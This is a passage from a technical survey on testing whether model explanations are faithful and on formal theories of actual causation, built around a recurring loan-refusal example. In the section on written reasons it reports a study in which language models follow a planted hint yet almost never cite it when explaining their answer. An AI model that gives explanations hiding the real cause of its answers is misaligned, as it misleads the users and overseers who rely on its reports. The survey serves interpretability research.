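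Despite these problems, researchers have started to use the scores as targets. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains an attribution method directly on deletion and insertion, so a good score on these tests is no longer independent evidence that its attributions are faithful. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also optimises the insertion curve, but to examine the hidden computation behind a high score. It notes that such a score shows only that the retained pixels are enough to make the network confident along that particular series of altered images.

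A method can also score better because it resembles the test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts deletion to language models by removing 5% of the words or word pieces at a time and recording how often the answer changes. It notes that if the test instead measured changes in probability, a method that scores each word by the effect of zeroing it out should in theory be unbeatable, because both would measure the same thing.

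### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve the problem of unnatural inputs by making them normal for the network. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), scores the pixels of every training and test image and replaces the top t% with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images:

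ROAR(t) = accuracy of the retrained network on altered test images

A good attribution method should make this accuracy fall quickly. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced the original network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a retrained network reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the strangeness of the images rather than lost information, which is why retraining is important.

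On three image datasets, gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop (a variant of gradients that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network) were no better than a random ranking of pixels. SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. One squares the gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

ROAR evaluates a retrained network, not the one that produced the attributions, which is a serious drawback that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a lender's network uses postcodes and ignores surnames, but surnames carry the same information. Once postcodes are removed, a retrained network can learn to use surnames and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a low score to an attribution that had correctly identified the postcode. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR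 measures which variables matter to a model's accuracy, not to any particular prediction, so it could not explain Alice's refusal even in principle.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a way to get better ROAR scores without knowing anything more about the model. They simply blurred the saliency maps. If A is a map, k(A) is the blurred map, X is the image and Z stands for the facts about the model and the attribution method, then

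I(Z; k(A) | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved the score in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later version of the test meant to remove such distortions.

The likely reason is that blurred maps remove solid patches, while scattered missing pixels can be inferred from their neighbours. On a set of bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left accuracy after retraining at 71%, but removing a random rectangle of the same area left it at 28%. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, so part of that success may have come from the shape of the removed regions.

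Song and colleagues also give an example in which a worthless explanation scores best. The correct label always equals pixel 1, and pixel 2 is irrelevant. Half of the attributions mark pixel 1 as important and half mark pixel 2, depending on the model. If we instead mark pixel 1 every time, retrained accuracy falls to chance, which is a perfect result under ROAR, but the new "attribution" contains no information about the model.

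### Scrambling the network

Instead of changing the input, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the network. For an image x, a trained network M and a scrambled one M′, they computed

similarity(map(x, M), map(x, M′))

using rank correlation and measures of visual similarity. If a saliency map depends on what the network has learned, the similarity should be low. In one version of the test they replaced the weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels. It could memorise the training images but did no better than chance on new ones.

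Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights coarse regions using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided Backprop failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. Their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network at all. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Its map of a bird still looked like a bird after several blocks of layers had been given random weights, but its correlation with the original map dropped to about zero when the comparison included positive and negative signs. The method multiplies gradients by pixel values, so the picture stays visible whatever the gradients are.

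Later researchers disputed how much these failures prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blamed the choice of images. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it, and similar maps would then be correct. They designed tasks without this problem, such as pictures containing both a digit and a shape, where the network must identify only one. Guided Backprop passed the sanity check on these tasks, and its maps highlighted the right object.

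Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, noticed that Guided Backprop did better than gradients and Integrated Gradients on a removal test, although it did worse on the scrambling test. They found two reasons to distrust the scrambling test as a ranking:

- It rewards noise. Two maps of pure random noise are unrelated to each other, so they get an almost perfect score.
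- Scrambling the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers ignore the grass in a picture, nothing above them can respond to the grass, and a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after. Some networks also have connections that bypass a scrambled layer, so their outputs stay correlated with the original ones.

The results also depend on how researchers generate the random weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021). Even with these caveats, a method whose maps ignore the network is unfaithful to it. But passing the checks is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass. Sarpong and Commey describe the checks as necessary but not sufficient.

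The idea has since proved useful for language models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined sparse autoencoders, small networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. A language model writes a description of each feature, and a score measures how well the description predicts when the feature is active. The paper compared trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with versions with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. The features in the random models were mostly trivial, such as responding to one particular word, so the descriptions could be accurate without revealing anything the model had learned.

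### Systems with known answers

Yona and Greenfeld could tell which maps were right because they had designed the tasks. In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) also used tasks with known answers, but on a larger scale and with logical formulae. They generated random formulae with 3 to 10 variables, trained neural networks until they computed each formula perfectly, and compared the attributions with a correct answer calculated from the formula.

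The difficult part is deciding what the correct answer is. An earlier benchmark by Tritscher and colleagues counted an input as relevant only if changing it would change the result of its part of the formula. For "true or true", this makes neither input relevant. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues think both are, and use a measure called the degree of responsibility:

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before the output depends on this one. An input that can never become decisive in this way gets 0. In "true or true", one other input has to change first, so each input gets ½. Alice's gender and credit therefore get ½ each. For Bob, bad credit gets 1 and being male gets 0.

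To compare methods, they measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the attributions and the responsibilities, which is 0 when the two are distributed identically. For shares P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

where KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of p × log(p / m) over the inputs. The results for formulae with ten variables were as follows.

| Method | Only AND and OR | NOT and exclusive OR allowed |
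|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.046 | 0.072 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.072 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.075 | 0.105 |
| Gradients | 0.146 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values | 0.175 | 0.269 |
| Kernel SHAP (an approximation) | 0.206 | 0.303 |

B-ReX, Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues' own method, estimates responsibility, which is also the quantity used as the correct answer. It estimates responsibility well, but the table can't show that an attribution should measure responsibility. Shapley values lose points partly because they describe something else. By size, a quarter of Bob's Shapley scores went to his gender, because the lending rule favours men, and three quarters went to his credit, whereas responsibility assigns everything to his credit and nothing to his gender.

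The mechanism is also less well known than it seems. A network trained to compute a formula perfectly gives the same outputs as the formula, but it may reach them by quite different steps, just as the two banks reach the same decisions differently.

### Editing one concept in a text

For text, single words are often the wrong unit. Someone who wants to know whether a model cares about an applicant's age needs a version of the application in which the age is different and everything else is as it should be. The effect of the change for this one text is

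effect = f(edited text) − f(original text)

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it predicts this effect. CEBaB, a dataset that Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, was the first benchmark of this kind. People rewrote short restaurant reviews to change one concept at a time, such as the quality of the food. Many popular explanation methods predicted the effects no better than a naive method that looked up a review with similar concepts. But the reviews were simple, there were only four concepts, and the rewrites depended on each writer's idea of what else should change.

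*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) generates the edits from a causal model instead. The causal model's equations set the values of concepts such as gender, education and work experience, and the language model GPT-4o turns these values into a text. GPT-4o also receives a persona and a template based on real writing, to keep the texts varied. Each edit applies the three-step counterfactual procedure to one concept, with the persona and template as part of the fixed background. GPT-4o runs without randomness, so it adds no other differences. The benchmark covers job applications, descriptions of medical symptoms, and interviews with nurses about the risk of violence at work.

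In the job applications, gender affects education and experience, so an edit to gender may change those too. Such an edit resembles the loan applicant actually earning more rather than the clerk typing a different number into one field. A correct explanation of how the program treats the gender field alone could therefore score badly on this benchmark.

Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models, all from 2024 or earlier. They measured each method's error in predicting effects and its order-faithfulness, which is how often it correctly identifies which of two changes has the larger effect. The best method searches a set of existing texts for one that already has the changed concept and otherwise resembles the original, as judged by a network trained on the same task. Its average error was 0.34, where 0 is perfect, and its order-faithfulness was 0.74, where 1 is perfect.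 Asking a language model to write the edited text gave an average error of 0.55 and an order-faithfulness of 0.49, about the same as guessing.

That reverses the result on CEBaB, where edits by language models had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well there because they are good at imitating the edits people make, which CEBaB used as the correct answers. If so, CEBaB partly measured plausibility. LIBERTy's causal models are invented and its texts are synthetic, so a method's score there may not carry over to real applications.

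### A model's written reasons

Language models can also explain their answers in words. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes two standards for these explanations. Explanatory faithfulness requires the explanation to reflect how the model decided, and it applies even to explanations written after the answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation, so it applies only when the model writes its reasoning before answering.

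Researchers can use the same kind of edit to check whether a model's explanations are faithful. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) changes one concept in a question at a time, measures how much the model's answer changes, and records how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. Faithful explanations often cite concepts with large effects and rarely cite those with negligible effects.

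A planted hint makes the cause especially clear. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, took 2,116 multiple-choice questions and added a sentence claiming that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The effect of the hint is

P(model picks that option | hint) − P(model picks that option | no hint)

The second term matters because models sometimes pick the option without the hint, here about 22% of the time. The hint raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. When asked afterwards why they chose the option, three of the four models in the study attributed the answer to the hint in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%. These models are small by current standards and gave their explanations after answering, so we can infer little from these figures about the reasoning a stronger model writes before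 it answers.

The explanations clearly leave out the main cause, but it is harder to tell why. The computation that writes the explanation may never use the hint and instead produce a made-up reason that fits the answer, or it may use the hint without mentioning it. The text is the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for signs that the explanation reuses whatever produced the answer.

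Researchers usually offer three kinds of evidence for such a claim: a few components account for most of the effect, copying internal activity from the answering stage changes the explanation, or the hint can be read off from the internal activity. Eftekharizadeh argues that each needs a control that goes through the same procedure but contains no information about which option the hint named. The evidence is then the difference

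specificity = effect of the real intervention − effect of the control

If the control does as well as the real intervention, the claim fails.

In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction in one model's internal activity that predicted the named option with an R² of 0.95. Intervening on it affected the explanation more than intervening on a random direction of similar shape, which many researchers would have accepted as proof. But a control direction, fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels, produced 61 to 76% of that effect, so most of the effect did not depend on what the hint said. One result in the fourth model passed its control, but the real intervention and the control had changed the model's activity by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes that reuse of the hint is "not established", which leaves open that it happens by a route nobody tested.

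### Checking the tests themselves

Faithfulness tests often disagree about which explanation is better. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposed to grade them by diagnosticity, the probability that a test prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D = P(test scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

This requires pairs for which we know the right answer. For attributions, the unfaithful explanation can be a list of random scores, but random text would be too easy to spot among written reasons.

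Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, solved this by editing what models treat as true. For the question of whether Rihanna is a singer, they edited one version of a model to treat her as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both versions answer no, but for different reasons, so "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first and an unfaithful one for the second. They built such pairs for fact-checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step reasoning, and used them to grade seven tests on two models from 2024.

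Four of the tests alter the reasoning a model wrote before its answer and measure how much the answer's probability changes. If the explanation is faithful, cutting the reasoning short, replacing it with filler or adding mistakes should change the probability a lot, while paraphrasing should barely change it. The table gives the diagnosticity of these four tests on two of the tasks.

| Change to the reasoning | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
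|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
| Replace it with filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Add mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Paraphrase it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |

Random guessing would score 0.5. No test scored significantly higher for both models on every task, and on multi-step reasoning, none did so for either model. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test, scoring above 0.5 in all eight measurements, but only five of those results were significant. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that cutting reasoning short has the same fault as deleting pixels, because half a sentence is an unnatural input and that alone can change the answer.

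Tests that return only a yes or no did much worse, often scoring below 0.1. One of them inserts a random word into the question and marks an explanation unfaithful if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word. It scored 0.000 throughout. These scores are low largely because a yes-or-no test gives both explanations in most pairs the same verdict, and the formula counts a tie as a failure, just as it does a wrong choice. Using changes in probability instead raised the filler test's score from 0.008 to 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen.

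These grades are reliable only if the edits to the models worked. To check this, Zaman and Srivastava measured whether each edited model's supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to that model than the other explanation. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but for analogies it was less than half the time, so the results on that task are hard to interpret. The tests did not do consistently better on larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters. The filler test did very well on one model's fact-checking and very badly on the other's, so a faithfulness test's good record on one model is little reason to trust it on another.

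## Actual causes: which facts brought about this decision

Alice still doesn't know why Bank 1 refused her. Feature attributions assign equal responsibility to her gender and her credit at both banks. A better answer has to use the steps each bank took in her case, which the theory of actual causation tries to do.

### The but-for test

Lawyers and philosophers usually start by asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway. A but-for cause is an event without which the outcome would not have happened. This test works in Bob's case. If his credit had been good, he would have passed Bank 1's check and got the loan, so his bad credit is a but-for cause of the refusal. His gender is not, because Bank 1 would also have refused a woman with bad credit.

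Alice's case is harder. If she had been a man, Bank 1 would have checked her credit, found it bad and refused her. If her credit had been good, Bank 1 would still have refused her without checking it. Neither change alone would have got her the loan, so according to the but-for test, neither her gender nor her credit caused the refusal.

We could test sets of facts instead. A man with good credit gets the loan, so Alice's gender and credit together are a but-for cause. Urbaniak and colleagues find this unsatisfying because it means either that no single fact about Alice was responsible or that both were equally responsible, the same even split that Shapley values gave. Neither option reflects that the bank never looked at her credit.

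### Three conditions for an actual cause

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's solution is to change the suspected cause while keeping some of what actually happened fixed. They published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015 into what is known as the modified definition.

Let M be a causal model and u the background conditions, and write (M, u) ⊨ φ to mean that φ is true in that model under those conditions. Square brackets contain interventions, so [X ← x′] means the same as do(X = x′). X can be one variable or several. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

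1. The cause and the outcome both happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
2. There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w prevents the outcome: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. X contains nothing superfluous: no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

If the witness set W is empty, the second condition is just the but-for test, so any but-for cause consisting of a single fact is also an actual cause. The third condition excludes causes that contain unnecessary facts. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

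The variables in W must keep their actual values. Earlier versions of the definition allowed other values, and needed an extra clause to exclude the false causes that resulted.

Alice's gender meets all three conditions at Bank 1. The first holds because she is female and the bank refused her. For the second, suppose W contains only "failed", whose actual value is no because the check never ran. If Alice were male and "failed" were held at no, Bank 1 would grant the loan, since it lends to anyone who is male and has not failed. The third condition holds automatically for a single variable.

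Her credit is not an actual cause of the refusal. Bank 1 lends only to men, so it would still refuse her if we changed only her credit, whatever else we held fixed. The missing check is not a cause either, because the bank would have refused her even if she had been checked. Her gender is the only actual cause in the model.

Bank 2 looks at credit first, so there the result is reversed.

| Change to Alice's application | Held at its actual value | Bank 1 | Bank 2 |
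|---|---|---|---|
| Male | nothing | refused | refused |
| Male | failed = no | **granted** | refused |
| Good credit | nothing | refused | refused |
| Good credit | failed = no | refused | **granted** |

Her gender caused the refusal at Bank 1, and her credit caused it at Bank 2. Yet her attribution scores are identical at the two banks, so no further processing of those scores could recover this difference in cause.

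For Bob, bad credit is a but-for cause at both banks. At Bank 1 the check is a but-for cause too, because if the bank had skipped it, "failed" would have been no and Bob would have got the loan. Being male caused the check and the check caused the refusal, but being male did not cause the refusal, so actual causation is not always transitive.

The definition is less helpful for the lender that adds salary to five times the balance. Any applicant it refused would have succeeded with a large enough salary or a large enough balance, so salary and balance are both but-for causes of every refusal, however close the applicant came. Here an applicant would learn more from an attribution with a sensible baseline.

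### Preemption and overdetermination

Alice's refusal at Bank 1 is a case of preemption, in which one sufficient cause acts and thereby stops another from acting. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so otherwise. Halpern models this with variables for each throw and each hit:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
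- Billy hits = Billy throws, and Suzy does not hit
- bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

Suzy's throw is an actual cause because, with "Billy hits" held at its actual value of "no", the bottle would survive without her throw. Billy's throw is not a cause, since Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever Billy does. At Bank 1, Alice's gender corresponds to Suzy's throw and her bad credit to Billy's, so her gender is an actual cause of the decision and her bad credit is not.

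Overdetermination is different, because several sufficient causes act at once. Imagine a Bank 3 that always runs both checks:

- gender flag = the applicant is female
- credit flag = credit is bad
- loan = neither flag is raised

Under the same lending rule, Alice raises both flags. Making her male removes only the gender flag, and no fact we could hold at its actual value would remove the credit flag. She gets the loan only if both facts change, so the actual cause is her gender and credit together. Halpern calls each of them part of a cause.

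Alice's two scores are therefore both −0.125 whether the actual cause of the decision was her gender (Bank 1), her credit (Bank 2), or the two jointly (Bank 3). The even split is a fair summary only of the decision at Bank 3.

Earlier versions of the definition count each fact at Bank 3 as a cause in its own right, and some people will think so too. Halpern sees an advantage in the newer verdict because it distinguishes a fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started from a fire that needed both. Under the newer definition, each is a cause by itself only when the fire needed both.

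Another tradition treats causation as production, a process that runs from cause to effect. Urbaniak and colleagues, citing the philosopher Ned Hall's 2004 work, apply this view to Bank 1. Alice's gender enters the loan equation directly. Her credit could affect the loan only through "failed", which stayed false, so it contributed nothing. Urbaniak and colleagues take the agreement between the two approaches as evidence that the verdict does not depend on one definition. At Bank 3 the approaches give different results, since both flags fed into the refusal and the production view would count each as a cause.

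*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) combines the two traditions. It defines causes by what they contribute, for systems that mix discrete actions with continuous change, and then justifies the definition with a modified but-for test.

### Who chooses the variables?

The most serious objection is that the verdict depends on which variables are in the model. If we leave out the intermediate steps and keep only gender, credit and loan, both banks have the same single equation, under which men with good credit get the loan. When we change Alice's gender, the only other variable we can hold fixed is her bad credit, which still blocks the loan. Her gender likewise blocks it if we change only her credit. Her gender and credit are therefore jointly the cause at both banks, and the verdict no longer differs between them.

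One of Halpern's examples makes the problem look worse. Lightning strikes a forest while an arsonist drops a match, and either would have been enough to burn it down. In a model with just these two events, they are jointly the cause. We can add a variable for "the match was dropped and there was no lightning", and make the fire depend on the lightning or this new variable. The forest still burns in exactly the same circumstances. But the new variable is actually false, and if we hold it false and remove the lightning, there is no fire. Lightning is now the only cause, and the match is no longer part of any cause.

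Halpern considers this desirable, because someone who adds only that variable wants to know whether the lightning was responsible, though it would presumably also help the arsonist's defense.

This model has the same structure as Bank 1. Being female corresponds to the lightning, bad credit to the match, and "failed" to the added variable. If we doubt the lawyer's model, we need a reason to trust the bank's.

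One reason is that nobody has to invent the steps of a program. Bank 1's procedure has a step that works out whether a man failed a credit check, but no step that works out whether an applicant with good credit failed a gender check. A model of Bank 1 that used Bank 2's variables would therefore be wrong. The three-variable model leaves out steps that matter to Alice's question, though it isn't wrong.

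The choice of model can also be stated and tested. Halpern's definition is explicitly relative to a model, so people who disagree about a verdict can compare their variables and equations. An engineer could then submit a male version of Alice's application, force "failed" to no, and see whether the program grants the loan. Attributions similarly depend on the choice of baseline, and often no fact about the program determines which baseline to use.

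These replies deal with the three-variable model, but they don't make the verdict independent of how someone wrote the code. Suppose a programmer tidies up Bank 1:

- check = the applicant is male
- passed = check, and credit is good
- loan = passed

The bank still rejects women without looking at their credit. In Alice's case "passed" is no, and holding it there guarantees a refusal even if we change her gender. If we don't hold it fixed, a male Alice fails the credit check. Holding "check" at no also leaves the refusal in place. Her gender alone is therefore no longer an actual cause, and the cause is again her gender and credit together.

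The two versions differ only in whether a check that never ran counts as "not failed" or "not passed". Someone who traced which values the program read would identify her gender as the cause in both versions, and that seems the better answer.

Halpern describes a similar sensitivity in an example from Hall. A railway engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, and the tracks rejoin further on. Flipping the switch did not cause the train's arrival if one variable records which track it took, but it did if each track has its own yes-or-no variable. In that second model we can hold "took the left track" at no, and then the train would not have arrived without the flip.

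An auditor can partly guard against this by writing the model in several equivalent ways and checking whether the verdict stays the same. The verdict in Alice's case at Bank 1 changes under some rewrites but not others, so it should come with the equations that produced it.

### Networks without named steps

The argument that the program fixes the steps is much weaker for a neural network. The definition still applies in principle, because each unit is a variable whose value an engineer can read or hold fixed. But no unit is labelled "credit check", and the code gives no reason to prefer one way of grouping units into larger variables over the many others. An ordinary network also computes every unit for every input, so it has no obvious equivalent of a check that never ran.

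The second condition adds to the difficulty because it requires only that *some* witness set exist. With millions of units to choose from, a determined modeller may well find a set that supports the conclusion they wanted. Modellers can still state and test their choice of variables, but the tests have to show that the variables correspond to something the network computes.

Some researchers avoid the problem by treating the whole network as a single step. Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, finds actual causes for a classifier's output from its inputs and outputs alone. Bertossi also allows other features to take new values, as the original definition did. On this approach, Alice's gender and her credit are each a cause at all three banks, so the approach again fails to show how the banks differ.

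In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) also keep the network intact but add a causal model of the applicant. In their example, a network gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor.

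High expenses are a but-for cause, because without them the risk falls to 0.41. Negative cashflow is a cause only with a witness, meaning a variable we hold at its actual value. In this applicant's circumstances, removing negative cashflow would create unsecured exposure, and the risk would stay high. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, removing negative cashflow lowers the risk below 0.5.

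These verdicts reflect how the facts of someone's life affect one another, which is useful for advice, but they contain no information about the steps inside the network.

### Normality and rival definitions

The definition sometimes classifies something as a cause when people would not. Halpern describes a bodyguard who puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin who adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we keep the poison but remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under every version of the definition. Most people think this is unreasonable, since the antidote only cancelled a danger that it had brought about.

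To fix this, Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are, and accept a witness only if its situation is at least as normal as what happened. They exclude the situation with poison but no antidote because it contradicts the story.

But Alice's witness is also odd, because in it Bank 1 goes against its own procedure and treats a man with bad credit as though he had not failed the check. Anyone who appeals to normality needs to explain why this situation is acceptable and the poisoned coffee isn't.

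Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, finds a related problem in the work of Holger Andreas and Mario Günther, who have proposed seven definitions of actual causation in seven papers. Some of their earlier definitions used the structure of the equations to distinguish preemption from cases like the railway switch. Later ones rely on which events are abnormal. Beckers argues that these later definitions give the wrong answer when the backup cause is normal. For example, under their latest definition, Alice's gender caused the refusal at Bank 1 only if bad credit counts as abnormal. It would be strange if the answer to "did they refuse me because I'm a woman?" depended on how unusual bad credit is.

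The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an older rival, the NESS test. It defines a cause as a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning that some set of actual conditions was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without this one. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the test never defines "sufficient", and uses causal models to define it. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) formalises the test step by step, so that causes can act through a chain of intermediate events. Under this definition, gender is the only cause of Alice's refusal at Bank 1, which agrees with Halpern. At Bank 3, her gender and her credit are each a cause.

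Researchers have no agreed way to choose among these definitions. They mostly compare which causes each definition identifies in examples, but Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, argues that examples alone cannot produce a consensus. He builds twelve definitions from different meanings of "sufficient" and "necessary", and recommends one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some authors have stopped looking for a single definition and accept several. Halpern claims only that the modified definition is useful, not that he has proved it right.

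With the original equations, gender is a cause of Bank 1's decision about Alice under the production view, the NESS test and all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition. This agreement is better evidence than the result from any one definition. Where the definitions give different results, as at Bank 3, a report that names a cause should also name the definition it used.

### The cost of finding every cause

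Testing a suspected cause means searching for a witness set, and the number of possible sets doubles with each extra variable. Halpern proved that the problem is NP-complete when the suspected cause is a single variable. A proposed witness is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. When the suspected cause contains several variables, we must also show that no smaller subset of them would suffice. This makes the problem D₁ᵖ-complete, which roughly means it combines an NP search with a proof that another such search has no solution. Testing is even harder under the earlier versions of the definition.

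Finding all the causes takes more work because each variable can be part of the suspected cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. With n variables, that gives about 3ⁿ combinations, or more than 14 million for 15 variables.

In *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) reduce the work by reasoning backwards from the outcome that didn't happen. For Alice at Bank 1, a granted loan would require "male" and "not failed". She has not failed, so we can hold that variable fixed, and only her gender has to change. The algorithm repeats this reasoning through the whole model, moving from each variable to its direct causes. Woydt and colleagues proved that it finds every actual cause and nothing else.

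They tested it on 390 random models with 3 to 15 yes-or-no variables, and it finished all of them on one computer with 32 GB of memory. With 15 variables, the average time was 0.3 seconds for sparsely connected models and almost 13 minutes for the densest. At 16 variables it ran out of memory. Each additional variable doubles the memory needed, so a computer with more memory would not help much.

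Woydt and colleagues describe this as the first complete method. Strobel and colleagues also proved that their method is complete for models that end in a neural network. Their method rules out groups of combinations at once by calculating the highest and lowest outputs they could produce. With a limit of three minutes per case, it finished every test with up to 28 variables, or about 23 trillion combinations. At 30 variables, a third of the tests ran out of time. Strobel and colleagues used a powerful graphics processor and Woydt and colleagues used a single processor core, so the problem sizes the two methods can handle are not directly comparable.

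*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) describes a faster search that isn't guaranteed to be complete. The search keeps only the most promising combinations at each stage, and it can handle variables with many values and models that involve chance. It needs only a way to find out whether a given change would have prevented the outcome, not the equations themselves. However, someone has to supply a rule for judging which combinations are promising, and that rule differs from problem to problem.

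A complete list can also be too long to be an explanation. Strobel and colleagues applied their method to a network that flags households in the US food-assistance programme for review of possible benefit errors. The median number of actual causes per flagged household was 23. When they ignored the causal links among the inputs, the median rose to 50, and 14.9% of those causes were spurious.

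## Scores and image explanations built on causal models

A caseworker who receives 23 actual causes for one flagged household will want to know which mattered most. The Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't rank them, because an event either is a cause or isn't. Some methods score actual causes, and others change how Shapley values treat a removed feature so that the scores reflect causal links. For images, related methods search for a set of pixels instead of scoring each one.

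### Degree of responsibility

The simplest score is the degree of responsibility, which Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern introduced in 2004 and which served as the correct answer in the benchmark with logical formulae. It equals 1 / (k + 1). In a causal model, k counts only the other variables that must change from their actual values before the outcome depends on the event.

Suppose five loan officers vote on an application, the majority decides, and all five vote to refuse. No officer could have changed the result alone. If two colleagues had voted the other way, the vote would have been 3 to 2, and any of the remaining three could have changed it. So k is 2, and each officer's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/3. If the vote had actually been 3 to 2 for refusal, each of the three who refused would have a responsibility of 1. Unlike Shapley values, these numbers do not add up to a fixed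 total.

The benchmark calculated responsibility from inputs and outputs alone, so its scores are the same for each bank. The scores differ if the model includes the bank's steps. At Bank 1, Alice would get the loan if she were male and "failed" stayed at its actual value. Holding a variable at its actual value doesn't count as a change, so k is 0 and her gender has a responsibility of 1, while her credit has 0. At Bank 3, which always runs both checks, one fact must change before the other matters, so each has a responsibility of ½.

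Urbaniak and colleagues cite a 2010 experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado in which this measure predicted how people allocate responsibility better than competing models did. They also cite a 2016 study of database queries in which Babak Salimi and colleagues found the measure's rankings unintuitive and replaced it. One weakness is that k counts changes regardless of how likely they are, so two wavering colleagues count the same as two who would never have granted the loan.

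### Shapley values that follow causal links

SHAP needs a rule for filling in the features it leaves out. Causal Shapley values, which Tom Heskes and colleagues proposed in 2020, set the known features by intervention and let the others respond as they would in the world:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The ordinary Shapley formula then turns these values into scores.

The lender that adds salary to five times the balance shows the effect. Suppose the average applicant earns $60,000 and has $18,000 in the bank, for a total of $150,000. The applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 has a total of $200,000, so the scores must add up to the difference, $50,000.

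| How the missing field behaves | Score for salary | Score for balance |
|---|---|---|
| It varies independently of the known field | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| It responds to causes (Causal Shapley values) | $26,250 | $23,750 |

People in this example save 30% of their salary, so a salary $15,000 above average also adds $4,500 to the expected balance. Salary raises the expected total by $37,500 when it comes first in the order and by $15,000 when it comes second. Salary's score is the average of the two. The balance's score includes no similar extra amount, because putting money in someone's account doesn't raise their salary. SHAP by conditioning would include one, because a large balance is evidence of a large salary.

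This corrects the way conditioning runs causal links backwards, but it also changes what the scores measure. They now describe the applicant's finances as well as the program, which still counts each dollar of balance five times. If no feature affects another, Causal Shapley values are the same as SHAP's, so Alice's gender and credit still have equal scores at all three banks.

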